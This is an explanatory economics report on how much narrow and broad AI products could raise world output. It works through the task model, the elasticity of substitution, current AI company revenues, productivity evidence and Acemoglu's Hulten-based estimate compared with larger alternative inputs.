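# How far narrow AI products could raise world output, and how broad AI's competence must be to raise it a lot

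## World output, tasks and what makes an AI product narrow

How much artificial intelligence (AI) affects the economy depends partly on how well AI systems do particular kinds of work and partly on how many kinds they can do. Software that reads chest X-rays better than any doctor would be a good product but a tiny part of the world economy, whereas software that could do every office job would be a large part of it. Most of what AI companies sell, or hope to sell soon, lies between these two examples, and economists disagree about how far it could raise world output.

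Even people who expect AI to improve quickly disagree widely about how much it will raise economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, makes the forecast in its title, although Jones accepts in the essay that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), another blog post about Jones's work, forecasts that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Part of that gap comes from different guesses about the technology, and much of the rest comes from different assumptions about how the work AI does fits together with the work it doesn't do.

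### World product and who receives it

World product, also called gross world product, is the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. If a miller sells flour to a baker for one dollar and the baker sells the loaf for three, world product rises by three dollars, because the loaf's price already includes the flour. Adding up the value each producer adds (one dollar from the miller, two from the baker) gives the same total, so Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* can define gross domestic product, the same measure for a single country or region, as total value added.

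World output was $118.35 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. In April, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected $126.3 trillion for 2026 in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and its October forecast is above $128 trillion, as Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports. Most of the increase from 2025 reflects prices and exchange rates. The quantity of goods and services is growing much more slowly, by 3.1 percent in 2026 on the IMF forecast described in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). These totals use market exchange rates, which suit comparisons with companies' sales. Adjusting for the lower prices of things like haircuts and bus rides in poor countries gives a total of $210 trillion for 2025 in the IMF's table.

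Workers received 52.6 percent of world product in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*, down slightly from 53.0 percent ten years earlier. The 2025 share was worth very roughly $62 trillion. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) includes in labour income what self-employed people, who are almost half of the global workforce, earn by working. Nearly all the rest of world product is capital income, which goes to the owners of land, machines, buildings and patents, and a smaller part is taxes on production.

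Even a very successful AI company, with $10 billion in annual sales of AI services, would take in less than 0.01% of world output.

### Production as a set of tasks

Economists usually analyze a machine's effect on output by breaking production down into tasks, which are smaller units than industries or jobs. A task is a piece of work, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a socket, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Radiology is the standard example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are more radiologists today, on higher pay, and explains this by the tasks they do besides reading scans.

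Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a modern version of the task model. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm uses whichever costs less per unit of work. Suppose a clerk on $30 an hour checks 20 invoices an hour, at a cost of $1.50 each. The firm switches to software when the software's cost falls to $1.50 per invoice. It gains nothing at that moment, because the two costs are equal, but it gains more each year as the software's cost falls further below the clerk's $1.50. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

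Jones and Tonetti's model keeps the list of tasks fixed and lets the methods change, so "till the soil" is one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. This is a simplification, because new tasks appear over time. Nobody repaired computers in 1900, and Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that work of this kind did not always exist. The set of tasks used to measure what share of all work AI can do can therefore change too.

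In the task model, a task's cost share is the fraction of total spending in the economy that goes on it. This can be very different from how much people would miss the task, and it changes as prices change. Computers are now in almost every workplace, yet by Jones's figures information technology's share of American business income has stayed below 5 percent, because computing became cheaper about as fast as firms found new uses for it.

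Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery bakes a tenth more bread with the same bakers and ovens, its TFP has risen by a tenth. When the inputs change too, economists weight the growth of each one by its share of income. Suppose workers and owners of capital each receive half of income. If hours of work grow by 1 percent and the stock of capital by 2 percent, the combined inputs grow by 1.5 percent. If output grows by 3 percent, the other 1.5 percent is growth in TFP.

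Using this measure, Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the growth in TFP between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never put machines to work on any further tasks. If that is even roughly right, the spread of machines to more kinds of work has mattered far more than their improvement at tasks they already did. The estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to date the automation of each task, a step they themselves call "heroic", and because the result depends on an assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another.

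### How easily one task replaces another

A bakery has two tasks, making dough and baking it. If a new machine makes unlimited dough for free, the bakery still has only one oven, so it can sell only as much bread as that oven can bake.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If dough becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to oven time, σ is the percentage by which the bakery increases its use of dough relative to oven time. The table applies the standard constant-σ formula to a bakery that initially spends equal amounts on the two tasks and sells 100 loaves a day.

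| Change at the bakery | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the dough, same oven | 133 | 141 | 146 |
| Ten times the dough, same oven | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| Unlimited dough, same oven | 200 | no limit | no limit |
| Same dough, no oven | 0 | 0 | 25 |

When dough only doubles, the three columns are close together, so it would be hard to tell the bakeries apart from small improvements alone. The columns differ much more when the improvement is enormous, which is what people have in mind when they talk about advanced AI.

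With σ below one, the baker can use extra dough to save a little oven time, for instance by filling every tray to the edge, but such savings are limited. Baking is now a weak link, or bottleneck, which is an essential task that has not improved and therefore limits total output. Jones's examples of weak links include the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When σ is below one, spending also shifts away from whatever has become cheap, so the dough machine's share of the bakery's costs shrinks as the machine improves.

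If the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, the bakery still sells nothing without an oven, but output has no ceiling because more dough can always save some oven time. The two tasks keep constant shares of total cost. If the elasticity is above one, the bakery can manage without the oven, perhaps by selling raw dough for customers to bake at home, and the task that improves takes a growing share of spending. An economy like that could become very rich by getting very good at a few tasks.

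Jones and Tonetti assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. Within a single task, however, they treat a machine and a worker as perfect substitutes. For example, software may completely replace a clerk who checks invoices, but checking more invoices can't replace delivering the goods.

The bakery has only one oven this month, but it can add more over the next ten years. If making dough used to take half of the bakery's budget, automating it frees that money, which the bakery can eventually spend on a second oven and someone to tend it. Output then doubles, even if every loaf needs a fixed amount of baking. This movement of workers and capital from automated tasks to the remaining tasks is called reallocation. How much it raises output depends on the automated task's initial share of costs and on whether the people who made dough can learn to bake.

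### Three things that people call narrow

A narrow AI product does one kind of work, or a few closely related kinds, whatever the model underneath it can do. "Model" here means the trained AI system, not the service a company builds around it. The distinction matters because people use "narrow AI" to mean quite different things.

People sometimes use "narrow AI" to mean a model that can do only one thing. Jones and Tonetti give AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein, as an example of a specialised model automating part of research. A company couldn't sell AlphaFold for bookkeeping, because the model can't do it.

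At other times they mean a general model that a company sells for one use. A contract-review service may run on a language model that could also write software or plan a holiday. The service is narrow because of its instructions, its connections to a law firm's files, its price and its promises to the customer. The seller can start handling invoices without inventing a new kind of AI, though it may still have a lot of routine work to do on the connections and the promises.

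Sometimes the subject is a collection of narrow products that together cover many uses. Five hundred products that each cover a different thousandth of the world's work would together cover half of it, and each would still be narrow. Work covered by two products counts only once. Passing work from one product to the next is also a task, and people will have to do it if no product does.

So a model, a product and a collection of products each have their own breadth, and a claim that "narrow AI" can or cannot transform the economy means little unless the speaker specifies which one they mean.

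Breadth of competence is the share of the economy's work, weighted by cost, that an AI system can do about as well as the people who now do it. Because of the weighting, a system can have many skills but very little breadth, as would one that played forty board games and wrote sonnets in sixty languages. A system that could only drive would have a good deal of breadth if it could drive any vehicle anywhere, because the economy spends so much on driving.

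Published figures rarely measure exactly this. The International Labour Organization reports that 16.3 percent of the world's workers are in roles with medium exposure to generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or computer code) and 7.5 percent are in roles with high exposure. These figures count every worker equally, regardless of pay. High exposure is most common in high-skill occupations, which tend to pay more, so weighting by pay would probably raise the high-exposure share. Exposure also covers tasks that AI could automate, a looser standard than doing them as well as a person does.

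The share AI masters also depends on whether it is measured against labour income or world product. If AI mastered a tenth of all paid work, measured by earnings, that work would account for about $6 trillion of labour income but only about 5 percent of world product, because nearly half of world product goes to capital and taxes.

A large block of work is remote-capable, meaning that a person could do it entirely through a computer. Jones makes a similar division between cognitive tasks, which AI could do alone, and physical tasks, which need AI plus robots, but some cognitive tasks are not remote-capable. A nurse judging whether a patient looks worse than yesterday, for example, has to be in the room.

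### The question in two parts

In these terms, the question is how much a given breadth of competence adds to world product and how much breadth it would take to double world product.

The two parts of the question concern the same relationship read in opposite directions, but people tend to use different evidence for each. Work on the first usually starts from AI as it is and adds up savings over the next several years. Work on the second naturally starts from an economy twice as rich and looks for what would still be holding it back. If the answer to the first is small, the answer to the second could still be almost anything because, as in the bakery, we can learn little about very large improvements from modest ones.

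Doubling here means producing twice the quantity of goods and services that the world would have produced without AI. This comparison is necessary because output growing at 3.1 percent a year doubles in about 23 years anyway. A one-off gain is also different from a lasting change in the growth rate. An AI system that raises world output by 10 percent over ten years adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years and then, if nothing else changes, stops adding to it.

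Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to transformative. People disagree about how long it lasts and whether output rises early in it.

The gain from partial automation also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) compares economies in which full automation eventually multiplies output a hundredfold, varying only how well tasks substitute for one another. The harder it is to substitute one task for another, the more of the gain comes at the end, when the last tasks are automated.

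## What AI products sell for and add to output today

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, together sell AI at a rate of about $131 billion a year, or about a tenth of one percent of world product. Their products could add more or less than this to output, because a company's sales don't measure its contribution to output.

### Revenue against world product

OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic's latest reported figure is $81 billion, as of October 31 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). The table compares both with 2026 world product of $128 trillion and world labour income of about $67 trillion. The labour income figure assumes that workers receive the same share of world product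 as in 2025.

| | Annualized revenue | Relative to world product | Relative to world labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of November | $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Anthropic, end of October | $81 billion | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Both | $131 billion | 0.10% | 0.19% |

So for every $1,000 that the world's workers earn, these two companies take in a little less than $2.

Annualized revenue scales up recent sales to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than revenue over the past year. Anthropic projects 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions over a year. Its actual revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Anthropic's figures include sales through partners in full, and Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had also included them in full.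 Using that figure, the total for the two companies is about $150 billion, or 0.12 percent of world product.

Other companies also sell AI, and some, such as Google and Meta, use a great deal of it in their own products. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A broader measure is total spending on AI computing, which the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey put at roughly $250 billion a year, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). That is about 0.2 percent of world output.

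These shares could grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the two companies' combined sales grew tenfold again, they would reach 1 percent of world product. Recent growth has been slower, though. OpenAI's annualized revenue has barely moved in two months. Anthropic's was already above $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), so it grew by at most 25 percent in the three months to October. At that pace, it would grow about 2.4-fold in a year.

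### Why revenue is not the gain in output

Anthropic spent 58 percent of its third-quarter revenue on computing power (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If it bought all of that from other companies, its own value added was at most $7 billion of the quarter's $17 billion in revenue. Data-centre owners, chipmakers and power companies added much of the rest. Their share still counts toward world output, but some of their engineers, factories and power stations would have produced something else if AI companies hadn't used them. To find what AI adds to output, we have to subtract the value of what they would have produced instead.

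Buyers usually gain more than they pay. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a year for contract-review software that saves its staff 40 hours of work worth $2,000, and the seller uses $800 of engineering, chips and electricity to provide it. If the staff spend those 40 hours on equally useful work, the economy gains $2,000 of work and gives up $800 of other output, so total output rises by $1,200. The law firm keeps $1,000 of that and the seller keeps $200. If the staff instead spend the 40 hours waiting for a partner to sign the contracts, the economy uses up $800 of resources and produces nothing extra.

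Nobody has a reliable figure for how much buyers gain per dollar across all AI products, but the gain would have to be very high for the total to be large today. If each dollar spent on OpenAI's and Anthropic's products produced ten dollars' worth of work, that work would be worth about $1.3 trillion, or 1 percent of world product, before subtracting costs.

Some of the benefit of AI products is missing from output statistics. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that half of American adults had used AI in the week before the survey, and that half of the users with jobs used it mainly for personal tasks. Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home. If a free chatbot helps someone fill in a tax form, GDP hardly changes. If that person used to pay an accountant $200 for the same help, GDP falls by $200 until somebody spends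 the money on something else.

Falling prices also make revenue a poor measure of how much AI companies supply. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. A company whose revenue stays flat while its prices fall that fast is supplying far more AI than it did a year ago. Statisticians therefore have to separate changes in quantity from changes in price, which is hard in services, where they often infer output from revenue.

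### Building AI and using it

AI can raise measured output both when companies spend money building it and when other companies produce more by using it. Building and equipping a data centre counts towards GDP as investment, even if nobody ever does anything useful with its computers. Most of the visible effect so far comes from building. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent, according to Epoch AI.

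Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If it stayed at 1.4 percent of GDP, it would account for only 1.4 percent of growth. Using AI well could raise output for much longer, since firms would get more from the same workers and equipment each year.

The building boom also adds less to American GDP than the spending suggests, because GDP excludes imports and much of the hardware comes from abroad (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, reports that the net contribution swings widely from quarter to quarter because jumps in imports offset much of the investment. This problem mostly disappears for world output, which should still include the value of a server that the United States imports, since another country produced it.

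However, US GDP statistics do miss some of that value. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) traces the gap to Nvidia, an American company that designs AI chips, has foreign contractors make them and sells them to foreign server makers. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000. The server maker puts it into a server, which it sells to an American data centre for $50,000. American statisticians add $50,000 for the investment and subtract $50,000 for the import, which leaves zero. They should also add a $30,000 export for the value Nvidia created in the United States, but they don't because the chip was never shipped from the United States and no foreign company paid separately for the design.

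Epoch AI estimates that this gap has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, which is large relative to the latest quarterly figure of 1.5 percent. The estimate uses Nvidia's American operating income as a reasonable but inexact proxy for the missing value. The gap could reach almost two points a year by the end of 2028, but only if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially.

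Taiwan, where contractors make Nvidia's chips, correctly leaves Nvidia's margin out of its GDP, so the margin appears nowhere in gross world product. Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026, so the missing amount is roughly 0.1 percent of world product, nearly as much as OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales. Correcting the statistics would show that building AI has added more to output than we thought, but not whether law firms and hospitals are producing more by using it.

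### Productivity so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), is the best summary of how AI has affected the American economy. They find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and that prices of inputs such as memory chips have risen enough to push up overall inflation. AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of that change came before generative AI had spread far, so AI probably wasn't the main cause. Carollo and colleagues still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

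Soto and colleagues looked for AI's effect on productivity by comparing industries. If AI were already raising productivity much, output per hour should be growing faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, such as finance and information, than in construction or transport. It is growing faster in those industries, but that pattern has been fairly consistent over time, so it could easily have nothing to do with AI.

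In experiments on particular tasks, AI consistently makes workers more productive, but Soto and colleagues suggest that these gains may not raise the whole firm's output. If programmers spend a quarter of their time writing code and AI cuts that time by 20 percent, they save 5 percent of their working time. But if new software still has to wait for the same testers and customer approvals, the company may release no more of it than before. An experiment can therefore correctly measure an improvement on one task even when a weak link elsewhere in the firm keeps output from rising.

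American executives surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. Executives may be too optimistic, or they may notice better products before the improvement shows up in the accounts. Soto and colleagues point out that official statistics may also obscure gains from AI, because statisticians may credit them to extra equipment when they should count as total factor productivity, or may find them scattered across all the industries that buy AI services.

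### How widely and how deeply people use AI

Surveys give different figures for the share of firms that use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) puts the Census share at about a quarter now. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI. The Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks, and a survey with a looser question will get a higher number. A survey that reaches more large firms will too, because most firms are small and large firms are more likely to use AI.

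How much work AI does at the firms that have it matters more for output than how many firms have it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share hadn't grown since the previous survey.

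Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much work AI has taken over from people. In July 2026 Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common office tasks, such as analyzing data and keeping records. A fifth of them said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. AI is therefore replacing human work, but only in a small part of most jobs. The share was highest for designing software, where 10 percent of the workers who did the task had handed all or nearly all of it to AI. For each of the other nine tasks the share was below 7 percent.

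Workers said a task took less time in 37 percent of cases when AI helped with part of it, and in 53 percent when AI did most or all of it. About one task in six took longer than before. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), roughly a third of those who used AI at work said it had cut one or two hours from their tasks. The most common use was searching for information or technical help.

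If the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily each save an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, together they save roughly 0.6 percent of all the hours that employees work. Occasional users would raise this figure, and people who waste the time they save would lower it. Spread over two or three years, a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish in national statistics from the usual ups and downs in productivity.

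### Slow adoption or limited competence

One explanation for the small effect is that firms have been slow to adopt AI that could already do much more for them. Electricity is the usual comparison. American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the switch took until the 1940s to complete (Rinehart, 2026). To get the full benefit, owners had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power. A company using AI may likewise have to reorganise its records, change who approves what and retrain its staff.

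If this explanation is right, output would keep rising for many years even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, because more firms would learn to use existing AI. Productivity should already be growing faster at firms that adopted AI early and reorganised around it than at similar firms that didn't. The productivity gap between industries more and less exposed to AI should start to widen soon.

The other explanation is that today's products aren't competent enough. They do parts of tasks, or do whole tasks too unreliably to be left alone, so people still have to check and finish the work. In that case, if AI stopped improving, the gains would level off soon after most firms had adopted it, and even the heaviest users would produce only modestly more. Raising output further would require better AI, which should help firms that already use AI without a long wait for them to reorganise. The economist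 Daron Acemoglu leans towards this explanation when he argues that the tasks current models are meant for can't easily produce very large gains. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts him with Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive gains.

The evidence so far doesn't show very well whether AI's competence or slow adoption is the limit. Workers save time more often when AI does most of a task, which suggests that competence is the limit, but perhaps they hand over whole tasks only where AI was already good at them. Anthropic's sales could fit either explanation. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which normally means that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Slow adoption predicts that existing customers will use the product more over time, but Anthropic's models also improved a great deal during that year, so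 the same customers may be buying more because the product can do more.

Studying firms that kept the same model for several years would help, but few firms would do that while better models keep coming out. The two causes also affect each other. Soto and colleagues note that a firm needs reliable and often costly integration before AI can take over a complete workflow, and an unreliable model makes that integration more expensive. A firm that tries AI, finds too many mistakes and waits for the next version will look like a slow adopter in the surveys, even though the product's limits held it back.

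## The view that narrow AI adds at most a few percent

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, has made the best-known case that AI will add little to output. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would raise world output by 7 percent. Acemoglu accepts that AI makes people faster at some tasks, but his estimate is low because he expects firms to use AI profitably for only a small share of the economy's work within ten years, and to save a modest amount each time.

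### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 that links savings on single tasks to the output of the whole economy. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one task raises TFP by the task's cost share times the percentage fall in its cost:

gain in TFP ≈ cost share × cost saving

Suppose a new AI product halves the cost of a task that makes up 2 percent of the world's costs. With world output at $128 trillion, the world was spending about $2.6 trillion on this task, and the same work now costs $1.3 trillion. The workers and equipment this frees can make $1.3 trillion of other things, so world output rises by about 1 percent (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01).

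In reality, people would also buy more of whatever had become cheaper, and some of the freed workers would move to unrelated industries. By Hulten's theorem, these adjustments hardly change the gain in output when the improvement is small. If an extra dollar spent on plumbing added more to output than one spent on accounting, firms would already have moved money from accounting to plumbing. Once they have done so, an extra dollar adds the same amount everywhere, so it makes little difference where the freed workers go, as long as they find other work.

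### Acemoglu's four factors

To apply the theorem to AI, Acemoglu needs the cost share of the tasks that AI will affect and the average saving on them. He calculates each from two numbers:

| Factor | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | Ratings of how much of each task AI could do |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | A study of computer vision |
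| Saving on labour costs | 27% | Two experiments with AI assistants |
| Labour's share of the tasks' costs | 53.5% | Industry accounts |

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks. Multiplying the other two gives a saving of 14.4 percent on each task's total cost. The gain in TFP is 4.6 percent of 14.4 percent, or 0.66 percent.

The exposure figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-4 to help rate what share of each task AI could do. Acemoglu combined the ratings by occupation and weighted each occupation by its share of American wages. The ratings included some expected progress, such as better software built on top of language models, so the 20 percent covers more than a chatbot could do in 2023.

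Even when AI can do a task, it may cost too much to use. A camera system could check a bakery's loaves for burnt crusts, but it would cost a small bakery more than the baker's wages for the few minutes a day spent checking. Svanberg and colleagues worked out such costs for computer vision (software that interprets images) and found that AI was worth buying for only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu assumes the same percentage applies to every kind of AI.

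Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of two results. People doing professional writing worked 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and customer service agents with an AI assistant completed 14 percent more work. He then multiplies the average by labour's share of costs, because AI that saves a worker's time doesn't necessarily save on the office or the equipment.

GDP could rise somewhat more than TFP, because firms invest more when investment becomes more productive. Acemoglu puts the ten-year gain in GDP at 0.93 to 1.16 percent, or up to about 1.56 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation. He points out that this extra investment doesn't make people better off, since they have to consume less to pay for it.

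All these figures are for the United States. Acemoglu expects similar effects in other industrialised countries and says much less about poor ones. If the whole world gained 0.66 percent, world output would be about $850 billion a year higher, more than six times OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined annualized revenue.

Better AI wouldn't change the result much unless it also did more kinds of work. Acemoglu assumes that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs in the 4.6 percent of tasks it affects. If it eliminated those costs entirely, the formula would give a gain of only 2.5 percent.

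### The same formula with larger inputs

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses different inputs in Acemoglu's formula and gets a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times his 0.66 percent. MIT Stone Center's online tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows both sets of inputs side by side and lets readers try their own. The last column of this table starts from Acemoglu's estimate and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time, from the top down.

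| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

Most of the gap comes from disagreement over how much work AI will do. Exposure and profitability together multiply the estimate by 6.5, while the larger saving per task multiplies it by 1.5. The difference in labour share isn't really a disagreement, because Aghion and Bunel took their 57 percent from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper.

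Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent exposure figure is the least secure of their larger inputs. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rated the abilities each job requires, whereas a study that rated tasks found only 18.5 percent exposed in rich countries. The 60 percent also isn't weighted by cost, and Aghion and Bunel simply assume that weighting wouldn't change it much. With the lowest and highest inputs they consider reasonable, their formula gives a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, and the low end is Acemoglu's estimate.

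They have a stronger argument for raising the share of tasks where AI is profitable. The 23 percent in the computer vision study is based on prices at the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI won't get cheaper over the decade. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, one estimate of the trend in computing, the same study implies that AI will be profitable for about half of exposed tasks after ten years. If costs fall by 50 percent a year, it will be profitable for about 80 percent.

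To estimate the saving per task, Aghion and Bunel also use an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster with AI. Acemoglu leaves this experiment out of his main estimate because he doubts that such a large gain would apply broadly. Including it, or allowing for cheaper computer chips, raises his estimate only to around 0.9 percent.

Aghion and Bunel also forecast AI's effect without the formula. If AI raises annual productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points. If it matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it will add 0.8. These comparisons are a useful check on the size of the estimates, but they don't resolve the disagreement, because Acemoglu doubts that AI will affect as much of the economy as electricity did.

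### Which inputs have aged

Acemoglu's exposure figure was probably too low even in 2024. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, attributes this to how Acemoglu read the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups and scored a task 0.5 if AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of it. Acemoglu wanted to count each task if AI could do more than half of it, but he took 0.5 to mean exactly half and left this group out. Arnon includes it and finds that 40 percent of American labour income is exposed. This correction alone would double Acemoglu's estimate to 1.3 percent.

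The 20 percent figure also looks low given how much people already use AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's own research institute, uses a measure of the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly. The measure averaged 14 percent across the economy in late 2025, even though it counts only one company's AI and gives half weight to cases where Claude assists.

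The 23 percent figure for profitability is now the most outdated of the assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about thirteenfold each year, or by more than 90 percent, which is far faster than even the 50 percent that Aghion and Bunel considered. But firms also pay to connect the model to their records and to check its work, and those costs fall more slowly. A figure between 50 and 80 percent looks more reasonable than 23 for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

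The 27 percent saving has held up much better. Arnon lists seven studies published between 2023 and 2025, with gains ranging from around 10 to 55 percent and an average of about 25. Korinek and colleagues use field trials and results from leading firms to put the fall in cost at roughly 26 to 36 percent. An Anthropic study of conversations with Claude implies a much larger saving, about 80 percent of the cost of a task. According to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's, the saving per task accounts for the whole difference between the two. But people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and a conversation doesn't show how long they spent checking the answer. Even field trials may overstate the saving. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, notes that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to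 use it well, which many employers don't do.

The formula gives a gain of 2.9 percent if 40 percent of tasks are exposed, AI is profitable for half of them, and the other two factors keep Acemoglu's values. If AI is profitable for 80 percent of exposed tasks, the gain is 4.6 percent. Both results are several times Acemoglu's estimate but still only a few percent. Arnon also starts from 40 percent exposure, but he expects firms to take a long time to adopt AI, so he projects a gain of just 1.5 percent by 2035 and nearly 3 percent by 2055.

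Korinek and colleagues estimate that, as of mid-2026, AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it about 10 percent of the time they do those tasks, so it is involved in 1.4 percent of all work. Combined with their estimates of the savings per task and a labour share of 60 percent, this implies that AI has already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent. The 10 percent is a judgement based on surveys, so the result could easily be off by half. This fits Carollo and colleagues' finding that the effect so far is small. But it is already around half of what Acemoglu expected in ten years, and most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

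### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. An easy task has a clear measure of success that AI can learn from, such as whether a program passes its tests. In a hard task, such as deciding which of two employees to promote, the right decision depends on many details of the situation and nobody can say objectively how well it turned out. AI then has to learn mostly by imitating people who do the task, so Acemoglu expects it to improve less on their performance.

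He estimates that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the hard ones. This reduces the average saving to 80 percent of his original figure (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) and lowers the ten-year gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative.

This changes his own estimate by only a fifth, but it matters more for anyone who wants to put much larger numbers into the formula. If AI spreads first to the tasks it does best, each further group of tasks will tend to bring smaller savings, so it may be wrong to triple exposure and raise the average saving at the same time. Suppose a third of Aghion and Bunel's exposed tasks are easy and AI achieves their 40 percent saving on those, but only 10 percent on the rest. The average saving then falls to 20 percent, which halves their estimate to 3.4 percent.

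However, the savings on hard tasks needn't stay small. Acemoglu had no measurements of them, and a better model can save more on old tasks while also taking on new ones. His argument is a good reason not to assume that savings on other tasks will match those on writing and programming, but it doesn't show how large those other savings will be.

### What the formula leaves out

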